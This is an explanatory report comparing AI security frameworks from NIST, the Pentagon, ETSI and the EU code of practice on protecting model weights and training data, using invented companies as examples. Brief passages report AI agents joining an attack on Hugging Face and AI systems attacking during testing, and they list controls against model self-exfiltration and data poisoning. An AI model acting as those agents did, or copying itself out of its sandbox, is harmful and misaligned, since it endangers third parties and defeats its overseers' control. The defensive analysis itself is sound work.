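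That assumption may be reasonable for the employer that screens CVs, but it is wrong for Corvane, the invented company that trains a large closed model, because Corvane's weights are valuable before anyone deploys them. Developers following PS.1.3 in the AI profile protect weights without waiting for deployment, so Corvane should apply SC-07(10) from the start of training. NIST will presumably have to change the assumption for its developer overlay.

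Another enhancement, SA-15(01), could fill a gap in the AI profile, which sets no limit on data of unknown provenance. SA-15(01) covers quality metrics, which NIST says can include acceptable levels of trust in the training data. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their own metrics. Corvane could make a limit on data of unknown provenance one of these metrics, and could then release the model only if it met that limit. The moderate baseline does not include SA-15(01), so Corvane would have to add it.

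### The Cyber AI Profile and training data

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which describes the security outcomes an organisation should achieve, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release a fuller public draft later in 2026.

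The Cyber AI Profile ranks CSF outcomes from 1 to 3, while SP 800-218A rates development tasks as High, Medium or Low. The mapping below shows this difference for training data, and is an interpretation, not NIST's own. The last column includes controls that NIST has only proposed for its predictive overlay.

| Question about training data | Task and priority in SP 800-218A | Closest CSF outcome | Control in the overlay outline |
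|---|---|---|---|
| Is the stored data safe from theft and changes? | PS.1.2, High | PR.DS-01, protecting stored data | SC-28, protecting stored information |
| Where did the data come from? | PW.3.2, Medium | ID.AM-07, keeping an inventory of data and its metadata | SR-04, provenance |
| Did someone poison the data before it arrived? | PW.3.1, High | None specifically | SA-15(01), quality metrics |

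The documents overlap most on stored data. A company that achieves PR.DS-01 for its training sets has met much of PS.1.2. They overlap less on provenance, because an inventory can list a dataset accurately without recording who wrote its contents.

They differ most on poisoning. If an attacker plants documents on a website before a developer collects them, the developer can store the data securely and still train on the planted text, because PR.DS-01 protects data in the state in which they arrived. NIST can add advice on poisoning under a CSF outcome, but the rank applies to the whole outcome, just as the ratings in SP 800-218A apply to whole tasks. A developer therefore can't use a rank for data protection in place of the High rating for PW.3.1.

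This difference is partly due to the intended readers. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, one of the profile's three focus areas, Secure, is about organisations that integrate AI into their own environment, for example to balance the load on a power grid. Many of them will never train a model, so for them, checking training data mostly means asking their suppliers about it. A company like Alder Valley, which both fine-tunes and uses a model, needs both documents and should take its training priorities from SP 800-218A.

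### The Pentagon's guide

The Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, already has a complete guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025). DoD issued version 2 on 14 July 2025, a year after the first version. The guide applies to any AI system that the department uses or operates, including systems that contractors run on its behalf. It does not apply retroactively, but DoD wants organisations to use it when they update existing systems and in their annual reviews.

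The controls come from CNSSI 1253, which selects SP 800-53 controls for national security systems. DoD uses CNSSI 1253 for its other systems too. It also refers developers to the SSDF and, "as appropriate", to SP 800-218A.

The guide separates an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage and networks that host it. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate. The model doesn't need its own, but it goes through a separate security assessment, and the results become part of the infrastructure's file. In simplified form, the process works like this:

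1. **Categorise the system.** The owners identify what information the system will handle and how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. This determines the starting set of controls.
2. **Tailor the controls.** The team decides which controls are appropriate and feasible, and records any deviations in the system's security plan.
3. **Build and test.** The team scans the infrastructure and any applications. If it finds a serious flaw, it fixes the flaw and retests the model, because the repair may have changed how the model works.
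4. **Authorise.** An assessor reviews the evidence, and the authorising official decides whether the system may operate.
5. **Monitor.** The team continues to scan the system, reviews its controls at least once a year, and checks whether new kinds of output call for a different category.
6. **Decommission.** The team destroys sensitive material, including training data, weights and test results.

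The third step is useful for any developer, because a security patch to a library could affect a model's answers, and a team that tested the model only before the patch wouldn't notice.

### Who may approve a departure

The authorising official is a senior person who accepts, on the organisation's behalf, the risk of running a system. Each part of DoD sets its own risk tolerance, so officials in different parts may reach different decisions about the same model. DoD does not let teams use tailoring to skip steps or accept unmanageable risks, and it specifies where they must record problems.

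| Situation | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| The team departs from the control baseline | It documents the deviation in the security plan, and the authorising official takes it into account |
| The deviation leaves a risk without a safeguard | The team tracks and closes the risk through a plan of action and milestones |
| The team cannot fix a high or critical flaw before deployment | The official refuses authorisation, or justifies the decision and records the remaining risk in the plan |
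| Nobody will monitor the system | The official documents and justifies this in the plan and in an exception to policy |
| The team skipped steps or has too little evidence | The team records the deficiencies in the plan, and the system gets only a limited authorisation with conditions |
| The team adds a model to an approved system | It assesses the model, and the official decides whether the system needs a new authorisation |

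This is clearer than the SSDF, which doesn't specify who approves omitting a practice. One person outside the team that would have done the work has to review the evidence and decide. Alder Valley's rule that engineers shouldn't approve their own omissions has the same purpose.

The plan of action and milestones fits some of these cases poorly. It is a schedule for closing gaps, but DoD also uses it to record risks that nobody can remove. For example, an official may accept the risk of a backdoor in a model whose training data are unknown, and no scheduled work will reveal them. Such an entry needs a date for reviewing the decision instead of a repair date, as in Alder Valley's record.

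### Long lists of controls

Most of the guide's detail is in an appendix that links threats to controls at each stage of the life cycle. The threats come mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research organisation MITRE maintains. The list for AI development alone has about 200 controls and enhancements, including all 33 enhancements of SA-8, a control on engineering principles. DoD indicates whether each one applies to the infrastructure, the model or both.

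The model column was the main addition in version 2, but some of its entries are hard to interpret. For example, AC-2(5) requires users to log out when they expect to be inactive, and DoD marks this enhancement for the model but not for the infrastructure. A model doesn't log in or out, so the entry must refer to people, but they could be the engineers who train the model or the staff who send it prompts. DoD's table only marks the entry with a cross. NIST's template includes a discussion of each control, which could clarify such entries.

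DoD describes the appendix as a starting point and lets the people responsible for each system choose which of the 200 items to apply. A team could keep 150 or 50, as long as it documented the deviations and the official authorised the system. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how much protection a particular model receives.

### How binding the guide has become

The guide contains guidance and best practices, but it also cites mandatory department policies. It was still in the Department of War's official library in July 2026. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new five-phase process for managing cybersecurity risk. Version 2 of the guide dates from two months before that announcement and follows the older process, so teams should check which process their authorising official uses.

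MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a later instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026 and covers AI tools that help write the department's software. For proprietary software, teams may use only AI services that the department has formally authorised and that were developed with the tailoring guide's security requirements. Suppliers must also guarantee that they won't use government data or prompts to train models for the public.

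It is unclear how a supplier could show that it meets the first condition, because the guide lets teams select their own controls and so sets no fixed requirements. In practice the authorising official will probably decide. A supplier that wants to sell to several parts of the department should ask each one which controls it has selected before starting work.

The instruction also requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This extends provenance from the model to the code it generates. If someone later finds a backdoor in a coding model, the department could look up which programs the model had helped to write.

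### The framework in the 2026 defence act

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more demanding for contractors. Part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025, it requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The department must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors follow the framework, which would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI under a contract or other agreement with the department.

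The law's definition of the technology covers most of what SP 800-218A covers. It includes source code, weights, development data, details of training methods, and software for evaluating whether a model is trustworthy. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and Congress wants it to draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible.

U.S. Congress also included several instructions about tailoring:

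- Security should be in proportion to the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the technology.
- The department should give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of national security systems.
- As far as practicable, requirements should be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and to the contractor's task. A company that only stores a model would have different duties from the company that trained it.
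- The department must weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development and deployment.

The second instruction could be hard to meet. National security systems have to withstand foreign intelligence services, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that protecting its weights against the most capable states would take more investment than it had yet made. If the department interprets the law strictly, even a leading developer might not qualify for contracts at the top level. The department could cite the fourth instruction as grounds for setting a lower requirement.

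Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report on the framework, but none for the framework itself. As of October 2026, no published framework is known, and it is unclear whether the department delivered the report. Contractors have a good idea of the subjects the framework will cover but no list of requirements to prepare for.

The department has meanwhile weakened one of the schemes that Congress told it to build on, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking how contractors protect sensitive government information. Phase II would have required many contractors to pass an independent assessment from 10 November 2026. The department suspended that phase on 13 July because of the burden on companies, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Contractors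 must still assess themselves and affirm the results every year. If the department added AI requirements to CMMC now, it would mostly have to rely on these self-assessments.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1512 of the same act requires a department-wide security policy for the department's own AI, covering risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. The department also had to give Congress a review of its current practices and gaps by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The policy could eventually replace parts of the tailoring guide, since both cover the same systems.

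### Easier audits, more documents

Working at the level of controls makes the most sense for organisations that already do so. A federal agency has people who know SP 800-53, a process for approving exceptions and assessors who check the results. If NIST tells it to scan after every significant model change, the agency can add a line to an existing plan. To use SP 800-218A on its own, the agency would first have to work out which of its existing controls serve each task in that document.

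How much the overlays ease an audit depends on which parts of a control NIST changes. In the 11 worked examples, NIST adds discussion to every control and fills in one blank parameter, but doesn't change the wording of any requirement. The discussion explains a control but doesn't add to what an organisation must do, so an agency could ignore the advice on separate identities for training pipelines and still argue that it meets AC-06. NIST will have to put more of its AI advice into requirements and parameters if it wants auditors to enforce it.

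The number of documents is a serious burden for a small organisation. To combine the two approaches for one model that drafts discharge summaries, Alder Valley's four engineers would need seven documents: the SSDF, SP 800-218A, the SP 800-53 catalogue, the SP 800-53B baselines and, once NIST publishes them, the overview of the overlays and the volumes on generative AI and developers.

These documents also depend on one another, so a change to one can make others outdated. In its guide, DoD bases the need for a software bill of materials on memorandum M-22-18, which M-26-05 rescinded six months after the guide was published. Similarly, if NIST adopts SSDF version 1.2 without updating the AI profile, the developer overlay's mapping will lack the seven new tasks.

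Delay may be the greatest drawback, because NIST scheduled the agent overlay last. In July 2026, when NIST had not published a draft of any overlay, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. An earlier draft might not have prevented the attack, but organisations that use agents now have to choose their own controls and may need to redo the work when NIST publishes its overlay.

A developer without an SP 800-53 programme would do better to start with SP 800-218A and borrow individual controls where its tasks are too vague. For retesting after retraining, the developer could follow the RA-05 entry and specify which changes trigger a test, the maximum time between tests, and who checks the dates.

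## ETSI's AI security standard and the EU code of practice

NIST and the Pentagon offer long lists of measures and let each organisation decide which to apply. Two European baselines give developers less choice. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of Europe's official standards bodies, sets minimum requirements for organisations that make or run AI in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter security rules, but they cover only the most powerful models. A developer that signs the code has to justify every departure from a list of security measures.

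### From a UK code to a European standard

Most of the standard's text comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The code is voluntary and supplements a separate UK code on ordinary software, much as SP 800-218A supplements the SSDF.

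The UK government planned from the start to turn its code into an international standard through ETSI. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The wording changed little in the process. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK, the government will now update its code to match.

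A European Standard is not a law, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to this one. Following the standard therefore doesn't seem to give a developer any legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

### Principles, roles and verbs

The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions.

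| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With at least one "shall" | With only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

In ETSI's standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard, "should" marks a recommendation, and "can" describes a possibility. For example, developers "should" keep a log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a model), and they "can" share this log with the organisations that run the model. A developer that doesn't share the log breaks no rule and doesn't have to explain why. The requirements bind only companies that choose to follow the standard or have promised a customer that they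 will.

The SSDF leaves companies to agree among themselves who does what. ETSI instead names the responsible role in almost every provision:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it.
- Data custodians control who may use the data and keep the data intact.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.

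A fifth group, affected entities, covers people and technologies that the system affects indirectly. One organisation can have several roles. Alder Valley is a developer because it fine-tunes a model, a system operator because it runs the fine-tuned model, and a data custodian because it controls the patients' notes.

Under the ETSI standard, a developer that finds a security threat it cannot resolve has to tell the system operators, who have to tell the end-users. Operators cannot plan around a flaw they don't know about, and the SSDF's flexible division of labour makes it easier for flaws to go unreported.

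### One provision in four settings

The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write a guide to its code, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. He expects organisations to follow the code's recommendations unless the type of model makes them inapplicable. The later European version, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has a broader exception. It covers any recommendation that is "not appropriate", and gives the type of model only as an example. A costly measure might be inappropriate for a small company even though it applies. ETSI's guide is not binding, however, and can't change a requirement ("shall") in the standard into a recommendation ("should").

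Both versions apply the provisions to four invented cases. The table shows two provisions. One recommends that system operators be able to restore a "known good state" after an attack or failure. The other requires developers that offer an API, an interface through which other programs send requests to a model, to protect it against attacks.

| Case | Restoring a known good state | Limiting requests to the API |
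|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on another company's model, for example by a small online shop | Back up the system prompts, the documents the chatbot looks things up in, and the settings | Limit requests so that nobody can attack the underlying model through the chatbot |
| Fraud detection, trained further from an open model | Back up the latest clean dataset and model versions | Limit requests |
| Large language model sold through an API | Keep secure copies of models, weights, checkpoints, settings and training data | Limit requests per user, to prevent bulk copying of answers |
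| Openly published model from a small organisation | Keep secure copies of models and training data, so that it can release a corrected version | Not applicable |

The shop can store its backup on a memory stick, while the large developer may need to protect many terabytes from loss and theft. But the shop's backup does not include the model, so restoring its prompts will not fix the chatbot if the supplier's model fails or becomes unreliable. In that case, ETSI suggests switching to a second supplier that the shop has already connected, or falling back on scripted replies.

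The last row, for open developers, has "not applicable" because people who download a model run it on their own computers, so the developer has no requests to limit. For the large developer, the guide recommends a limit of "X requests per minute per user" but gives no value for X, so the developer has to set it.

### Where the standard leaves room

Some of the standard's "shall" provisions are flexible. System operators shall apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An operator could therefore accept a risk because the fix is too expensive and still meet the requirement. The provision doesn't give developers the same latitude. The word "regularly" is also flexible, since under the guide, it can mean anything from continuous checks for high risks to yearly checks for low ones.

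ETSI is firmer about poorly documented models. A system operator that chooses such a model must justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed. It must also assess the risk, apply mitigating controls, and share the document with end-users in an accessible form.

Alder Valley would have to do all of this for its base model. It has already written a justification and isolated the server, but it hasn't told its doctors. The duty to tell them is useful because doctors who know about the gap in the training records may check each summary more carefully. But the standard does not define "well-documented", name an approver or set an expiry date, so Alder Valley's own form is stricter on those points.

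The standard is also stricter than NIST's profile about public training data. Developers have to document where they obtained the data and how they used it. They should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time, so that they can later check whether they collected a page that turns out to be poisoned.

### Who the EU code covers

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. One duty is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't list the measures required, but independent experts listed them in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025.

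Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers may also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's first objective states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit when it describes signing as bringing a presumption of conformity with the law.

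Corvane, which trains a large closed model, would probably fall under this chapter if it sold access in the EU. Alder Valley almost certainly wouldn't, because its model is far too small.

### The security goal and the listed measures

Commitment 6 of the chapter covers security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as requiring providers to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the model's life cycle.

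A signatory begins by writing a security goal that names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal has to include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and it has to take account of what the company's models can do now and will soon be able to do. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that which measures are appropriate depends on this goal. The code doesn't specify how much access an insider may have before the measures no longer need to stop them, so it is debatable whether a standard like Anthropic's ASL-3, which excludes employees who can reach the weights, is enough.

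The company then applies the measures in an appendix, which pairs each measure with the objective it serves. These are some of the pairs that concern weights and training:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure register of all devices and places that store them |
| Prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage | Access controls on every device with weights, and alerts when someone copies them elsewhere |
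| Keep weights secret in storage and in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, and keys held on a dedicated security chip |
| Prevent unauthorised access through software | Explicit permission for each person and program, multi-factor authentication, and an audit at least every six months |
| Reduce the risk of theft through software | Limits on how fast an interface can send data out |
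| Reduce the risk from insiders | Background checks on people who have or might obtain access to weights |
| Prevent a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes around models |
| Prevent sabotage of training | Checks of training data for tampering |

The list is more specific than anything in the ETSI standard or SP 800-218A. For example, an auditor can check whether two access audits were more than six months apart.

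### Replacing a listed measure

A signatory may depart from a listed measure, for example because its computers are set up differently, but it must then use another measure that achieves the same objective.

If Corvane's cloud provider doesn't let customers store keys on the security chip in each server, Corvane could keep them in a hardware security module, a separate locked-down device that uses keys without revealing them. The EU code allows this because it serves the same objective. Slower servers would not justify dropping encryption of the weights unless Corvane found another way to keep a thief from reading a stolen disk. The code treats cost only as a reason to look for a cheaper measure, while the SSDF could allow Corvane to leave a measure out because of cost alone.

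The signatory is the first to judge whether a replacement is good enough, and the code has no test for this. Under the general standard in the recitals (introductory principles that guide how people read the code), signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The recitals also encourage new methods that achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

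Signatories have three further kinds of flexibility:

- They can introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint may need less protection than the finished model.
- Some entries, such as outside security reviews, apply only "as appropriate".
- Commitment 6 doesn't apply at all to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download.

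The code's exemption for models weaker than the best open one makes sense for systemic risk, because thieves gain little by stealing a model when they can download a better one for free. But it may be hard to apply, because a closed model could be worse than the best open one at biology and better at finding software flaws, and the code includes no method for comparing them. The exemption also covers more models whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, so a company's duty to protect a model could end suddenly. The company would still have commercial reasons to protect the weights, and perhaps a duty to customers whose data they contain.

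### What signatories write down, and who reads it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sees much more than the public does.

| Document | What it contains about security | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The company's levels of risk, the measures it needs at each level, who is responsible, and a log of changes with reasons | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it |
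| Model Report | The security goal, the measures in place, and a justification for each departure from the list | The AI Office, before the model goes on the market |
| Incident report | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | The AI Office, within five days |
| Supporting records | Details behind the other documents, kept for ten years | The AI Office, on request |
| Published summaries | Shortened versions of the Framework and Model Report, without details that would help an attacker | The public, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |

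The law firm BCLP notes that the reporting deadline is shorter for some events. A company has two days to report that its model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The company must also review its Framework at least every 12 months after a model's release. It must list any instances where it did not follow the Framework and give the reasons. If those reasons could lead to further lapses, it must plan how to fix them. This is one of the code's most useful rules for tailoring, because a company that quietly stops applying a measure must either report the lapse or give the regulator a false account. The company must also assess whether the measures will suit the models it expects to develop over the next year.

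Developers that have never written such a document can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has blanks to fill in. METR wrote it from the perspective of an invented company, based it mainly on the EU chapter, and warns that it may not fully meet the code.

Customers benefit less from this arrangement. The published summary might not explain why Corvane had replaced a listed measure, in which case Alder Valley would have to ask Corvane for the reason under a contract.

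### The Commission's first requests

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market before that date. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company with inadequate security up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent two sets of formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. The first concerned safety and security, including protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data.

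It is uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about security. Arab 48 links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security measures, while Mondaq gives it only for copyright. Mondaq's version is more convincing because it describes the contents of each set of questions separately.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The article links the requests to attacks by AI systems during testing that summer.

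A request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. If it publishes its conclusions in enough detail, they could provide the first evidence of how strictly it interprets the departure rule.

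### Three ways to protect weights

The differences between the European baselines and SP 800-218A are clearest for model weights.

| | SP 800-218A | ETSI standard | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do? | Nothing; NIST recommends separate storage, indirect access, monitoring and further measures in proportion to risk | Put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, and publish hashes for components it releases | Set a security goal and meet every listed objective for unreleased weights |
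| What may it omit? | Any item, according to risk | Any particular safeguard, if the remaining ones are proportionate | A listed measure, if another meets the same objective; all of them, if a better model is freely available |
| What must it justify? | Nothing to an outsider; NIST wants it to document the parts of a model that secure practices don't cover | No separate justification for its choice of protections | Every departure from the list |
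| Who checks? | Nobody, unless a customer asks | Whoever assesses conformity, if anyone does | The AI Office |

The ETSI provision is worded as an obligation, but it is the least specific of the three about theft. A developer could restrict access to a folder, call this proportionate and claim to meet the provision. ETSI's guide gives better examples, such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and alerts for unusual reads of the weights, but a company may choose other solutions. A security team deciding what to do next will learn more from SP 800-218A than from the ETSI provision.

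The order changes once a developer publishes its weights. Commitment 6 of the EU code stops applying, because it covers weights only until anyone can download them. ETSI's duty to publish hashes and NIST's advice on monitoring integrity still apply. A hospital that downloads a model is therefore better off with a developer that follows ETSI or NIST than with one that follows only Commitment 6.

### Small teams, open models and vague wording

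One objection to the ETSI standard is that it requires too much of small organisations. Because Alder Valley has three roles, most of the 49 "shall" provisions apply to it, including AI security training for staff, a published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI doesn't rank the provisions, so the four engineers can't tell which to do first. NIST's ratings of High, Medium and Low are crude, but they help a team decide where to start.

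The guide addresses much of the objection about cost by scaling down several measures for smaller organisations. A small developer of an open model can train itself using free national guidance, separate its environments with lightweight containers, and meet the provision on vulnerabilities by publishing an email address and promising to answer within 48 hours. The developer still can't tell from the guide whether an assessor will accept these measures, because it deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity. ETSI covers verification in a separate document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK.

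The standard has developers send security updates and warnings to system operators, but open-source developers usually don't know who is running their models. The duty to provide updates applies only "where possible", and ETSI acknowledges that some provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models. The standard doesn't list those provisions, so a volunteer has to search the guide or guess. Posting warnings on the download page would be a sensible way to meet the duty, though only people who return to the page would see them.

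The EU code affects fewer small developers because few of them can afford to train a model with systemic risk. The European Commission foresees simpler ways to comply for those that do, such as exemptions from some reporting. These would reduce paperwork but not the cost of securing a data centre. Arab 48 notes that an open licence doesn't remove the duties if the model has systemic risk. Some large companies also objected to the code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, and may have to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate without the code as a common reference.

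Both documents also rely on words such as "proportionate", "adequate" and "appropriate", which assessors may interpret differently. The usual defence is that exact rules go out of date and cannot fit both a shop with a chatbot and a company training the world's most capable model. Under the code's recitals, signatories should also interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which makes loopholes harder to exploit but makes it harder to predict what the AI Office will accept.

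This defence works better for the EU code, which pairs each objective with a concrete measure, so the regulator can ask why a company did something else. The ETSI provision on weights has no default measure. A developer that adopts the ETSI standard can add one by using the code's format in its own profile, listing the objective, the normal measure, any replacement, and the reason for the replacement on one line.

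## What assessments and studies show about tailored practice

Under the EU code, the AI Office can ask a developer why it replaced a listed measure. A customer usually has only the evidence the developer offers. This evidence may concern adoption (the company seems to follow a practice), conformity (someone has checked the company against a list) or results (fewer or less harmful incidents). Good evidence of adoption and conformity doesn't guarantee good results. For example, Corvane could require two people to approve access to its weights and pass an audit of this rule, but two employees could still steal the weights together. Most recent guides and studies deal with adoption and conformity.

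### The CIS and SAFECode guide

In July 2026 the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode released version 1.1 of their guide to assessing software security. CIS is a non-profit that publishes a well-known list of security controls, and SAFECode is the industry body that defended the federal attestation. CIS (2026) describes the guide as intended for developers, customers and assessors. The guide arranges the SSDF's practices under six headings: secure design, secure development, secure default configuration, supply chain security, code integrity, and vulnerability remediation. A spreadsheet lists the activities, the roles responsible for them, and the artifacts they should produce.

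Lipner (2026) explains in *Secure by Design v1.1 A Guide to Assessing Software Security Practices* that the guide's first version, from autumn 2025, became the basis of a new ETSI standard, and that work on the standard exposed errors in the guide. The standard is almost certainly ETSI's *Software Security Development and Implementation Framework* (2026), which covers software in general and is separate from ETSI's standard for AI. The framework contains 42 specific actions and sorts developers into three Development Groups according to their resources. Each group has its own set of artifacts.

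A company can identify which of these groups it belongs to instead of debating every task. SAFECode's *Secure by Design* presents them as a way for organisations from lean start-ups to large enterprises to decide which activities come first. Customers can also judge a small supplier more fairly by holding it to what similar suppliers manage.

However, a developer's resources are a poor guide to the risk its AI models pose, because a company with 20 employees could train a dangerous model. Such a company should base the model's protections on what it can do, as Anthropic and OpenAI try to, and use its Development Group only for the rest of its programme.

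CIS's *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice* says the guide relies on evidence "rather than self-attestation" and names six kinds of artifact. The table below gives an interpretation of what each could show about an AI model.

| Artifact | Closest SSDF practice | What an outsider can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | PW.1 | Which threats the team considered | The team missed a threat, such as poisoned data |
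| Workflow records | Several | Who did a task, and when | The person did it badly |
| Vulnerability management data | RV.2 | How long fixes took | Nobody reported the worst flaw |
| Test results | PW.8 | Which tests a release passed | The model misbehaves on other inputs |
| Source code analysis | PW.7 | Warnings, and what the team did about them | A backdoor is in the weights, not the code |
| Root-cause analysis | RV.3 | Whether the team fixed the cause of a flaw | The team identified the wrong cause |

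Faking artifacts like these would be harder than signing the old federal form untruthfully, because a company would have to invent months of consistent records. But CIS goes too far when it says the guide helps organisations move towards "demonstrable security outcomes", since a threat model can show that a team thought about attacks but can't show that it stopped any. ETSI is more cautious, acknowledging that there are "no accepted quantitative measures of software security", so developers and customers have to rely on judgement.

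The new AI material covers AI agents, the security of applications built on language models, and the use of AI to model threats and to find and fix flaws. CIS and SAFECode want teams to review and test AI-generated code as they would code written by people. In its announcements, CIS does not mention protecting weights or checking training data. A model developer that uses the guide should therefore add rows for PS.1.3 and PW.3 from NIST's AI profile, with artifacts such as a log of every access to the weights and a report on each dataset the team rejected.

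### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product, so a customer can check some of a developer's claims about its supply chain. Governments published two sets of minimum elements for these lists in 2026, one for AI in May and one for all software in July.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) wrote its guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI between August 2025 and February 2026. The guidance adds elements to those for ordinary software. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists their seven clusters as information about the SBOM itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system properties and performance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary but could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.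 ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The July document, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), replaces a US government list from 2021. CISA wrote it with 17 partner organisations from the United States and other countries. The new list has 17 data fields, ten of them new, including a digital signature by the SBOM's author and a cryptographic hash of each component. The elements also apply to AI software, but CISA adds none specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 document.

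A bill of materials that follows only CISA's general rules may leave out files that are not code, which arguably include weights and training data. The hash field doesn't clarify whether these files must be listed, because CISA defines it for an "executable component artifact". A bill of materials could therefore meet the general minimum and still omit the two things that most influence how a model behaves. A customer buying a model should ask for the G7 elements by name.

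CISA's most useful change for tailoring is that authors should now state whether a field is empty because they don't have the information or because they are withholding it. The 2021 list let them mark information as missing without giving a reason. They should also have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have redacted. If they withhold essential data about a component, the customer may treat their whole list as incomplete.

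If Alder Valley gave its discharge software to another hospital with such a list, it would mark the source of the base model's training data as unknown and might withhold the names of the five hospitals that supplied the notes. The other hospital could ask Alder Valley for the names, but would have to ask the base model's producer about the training data.

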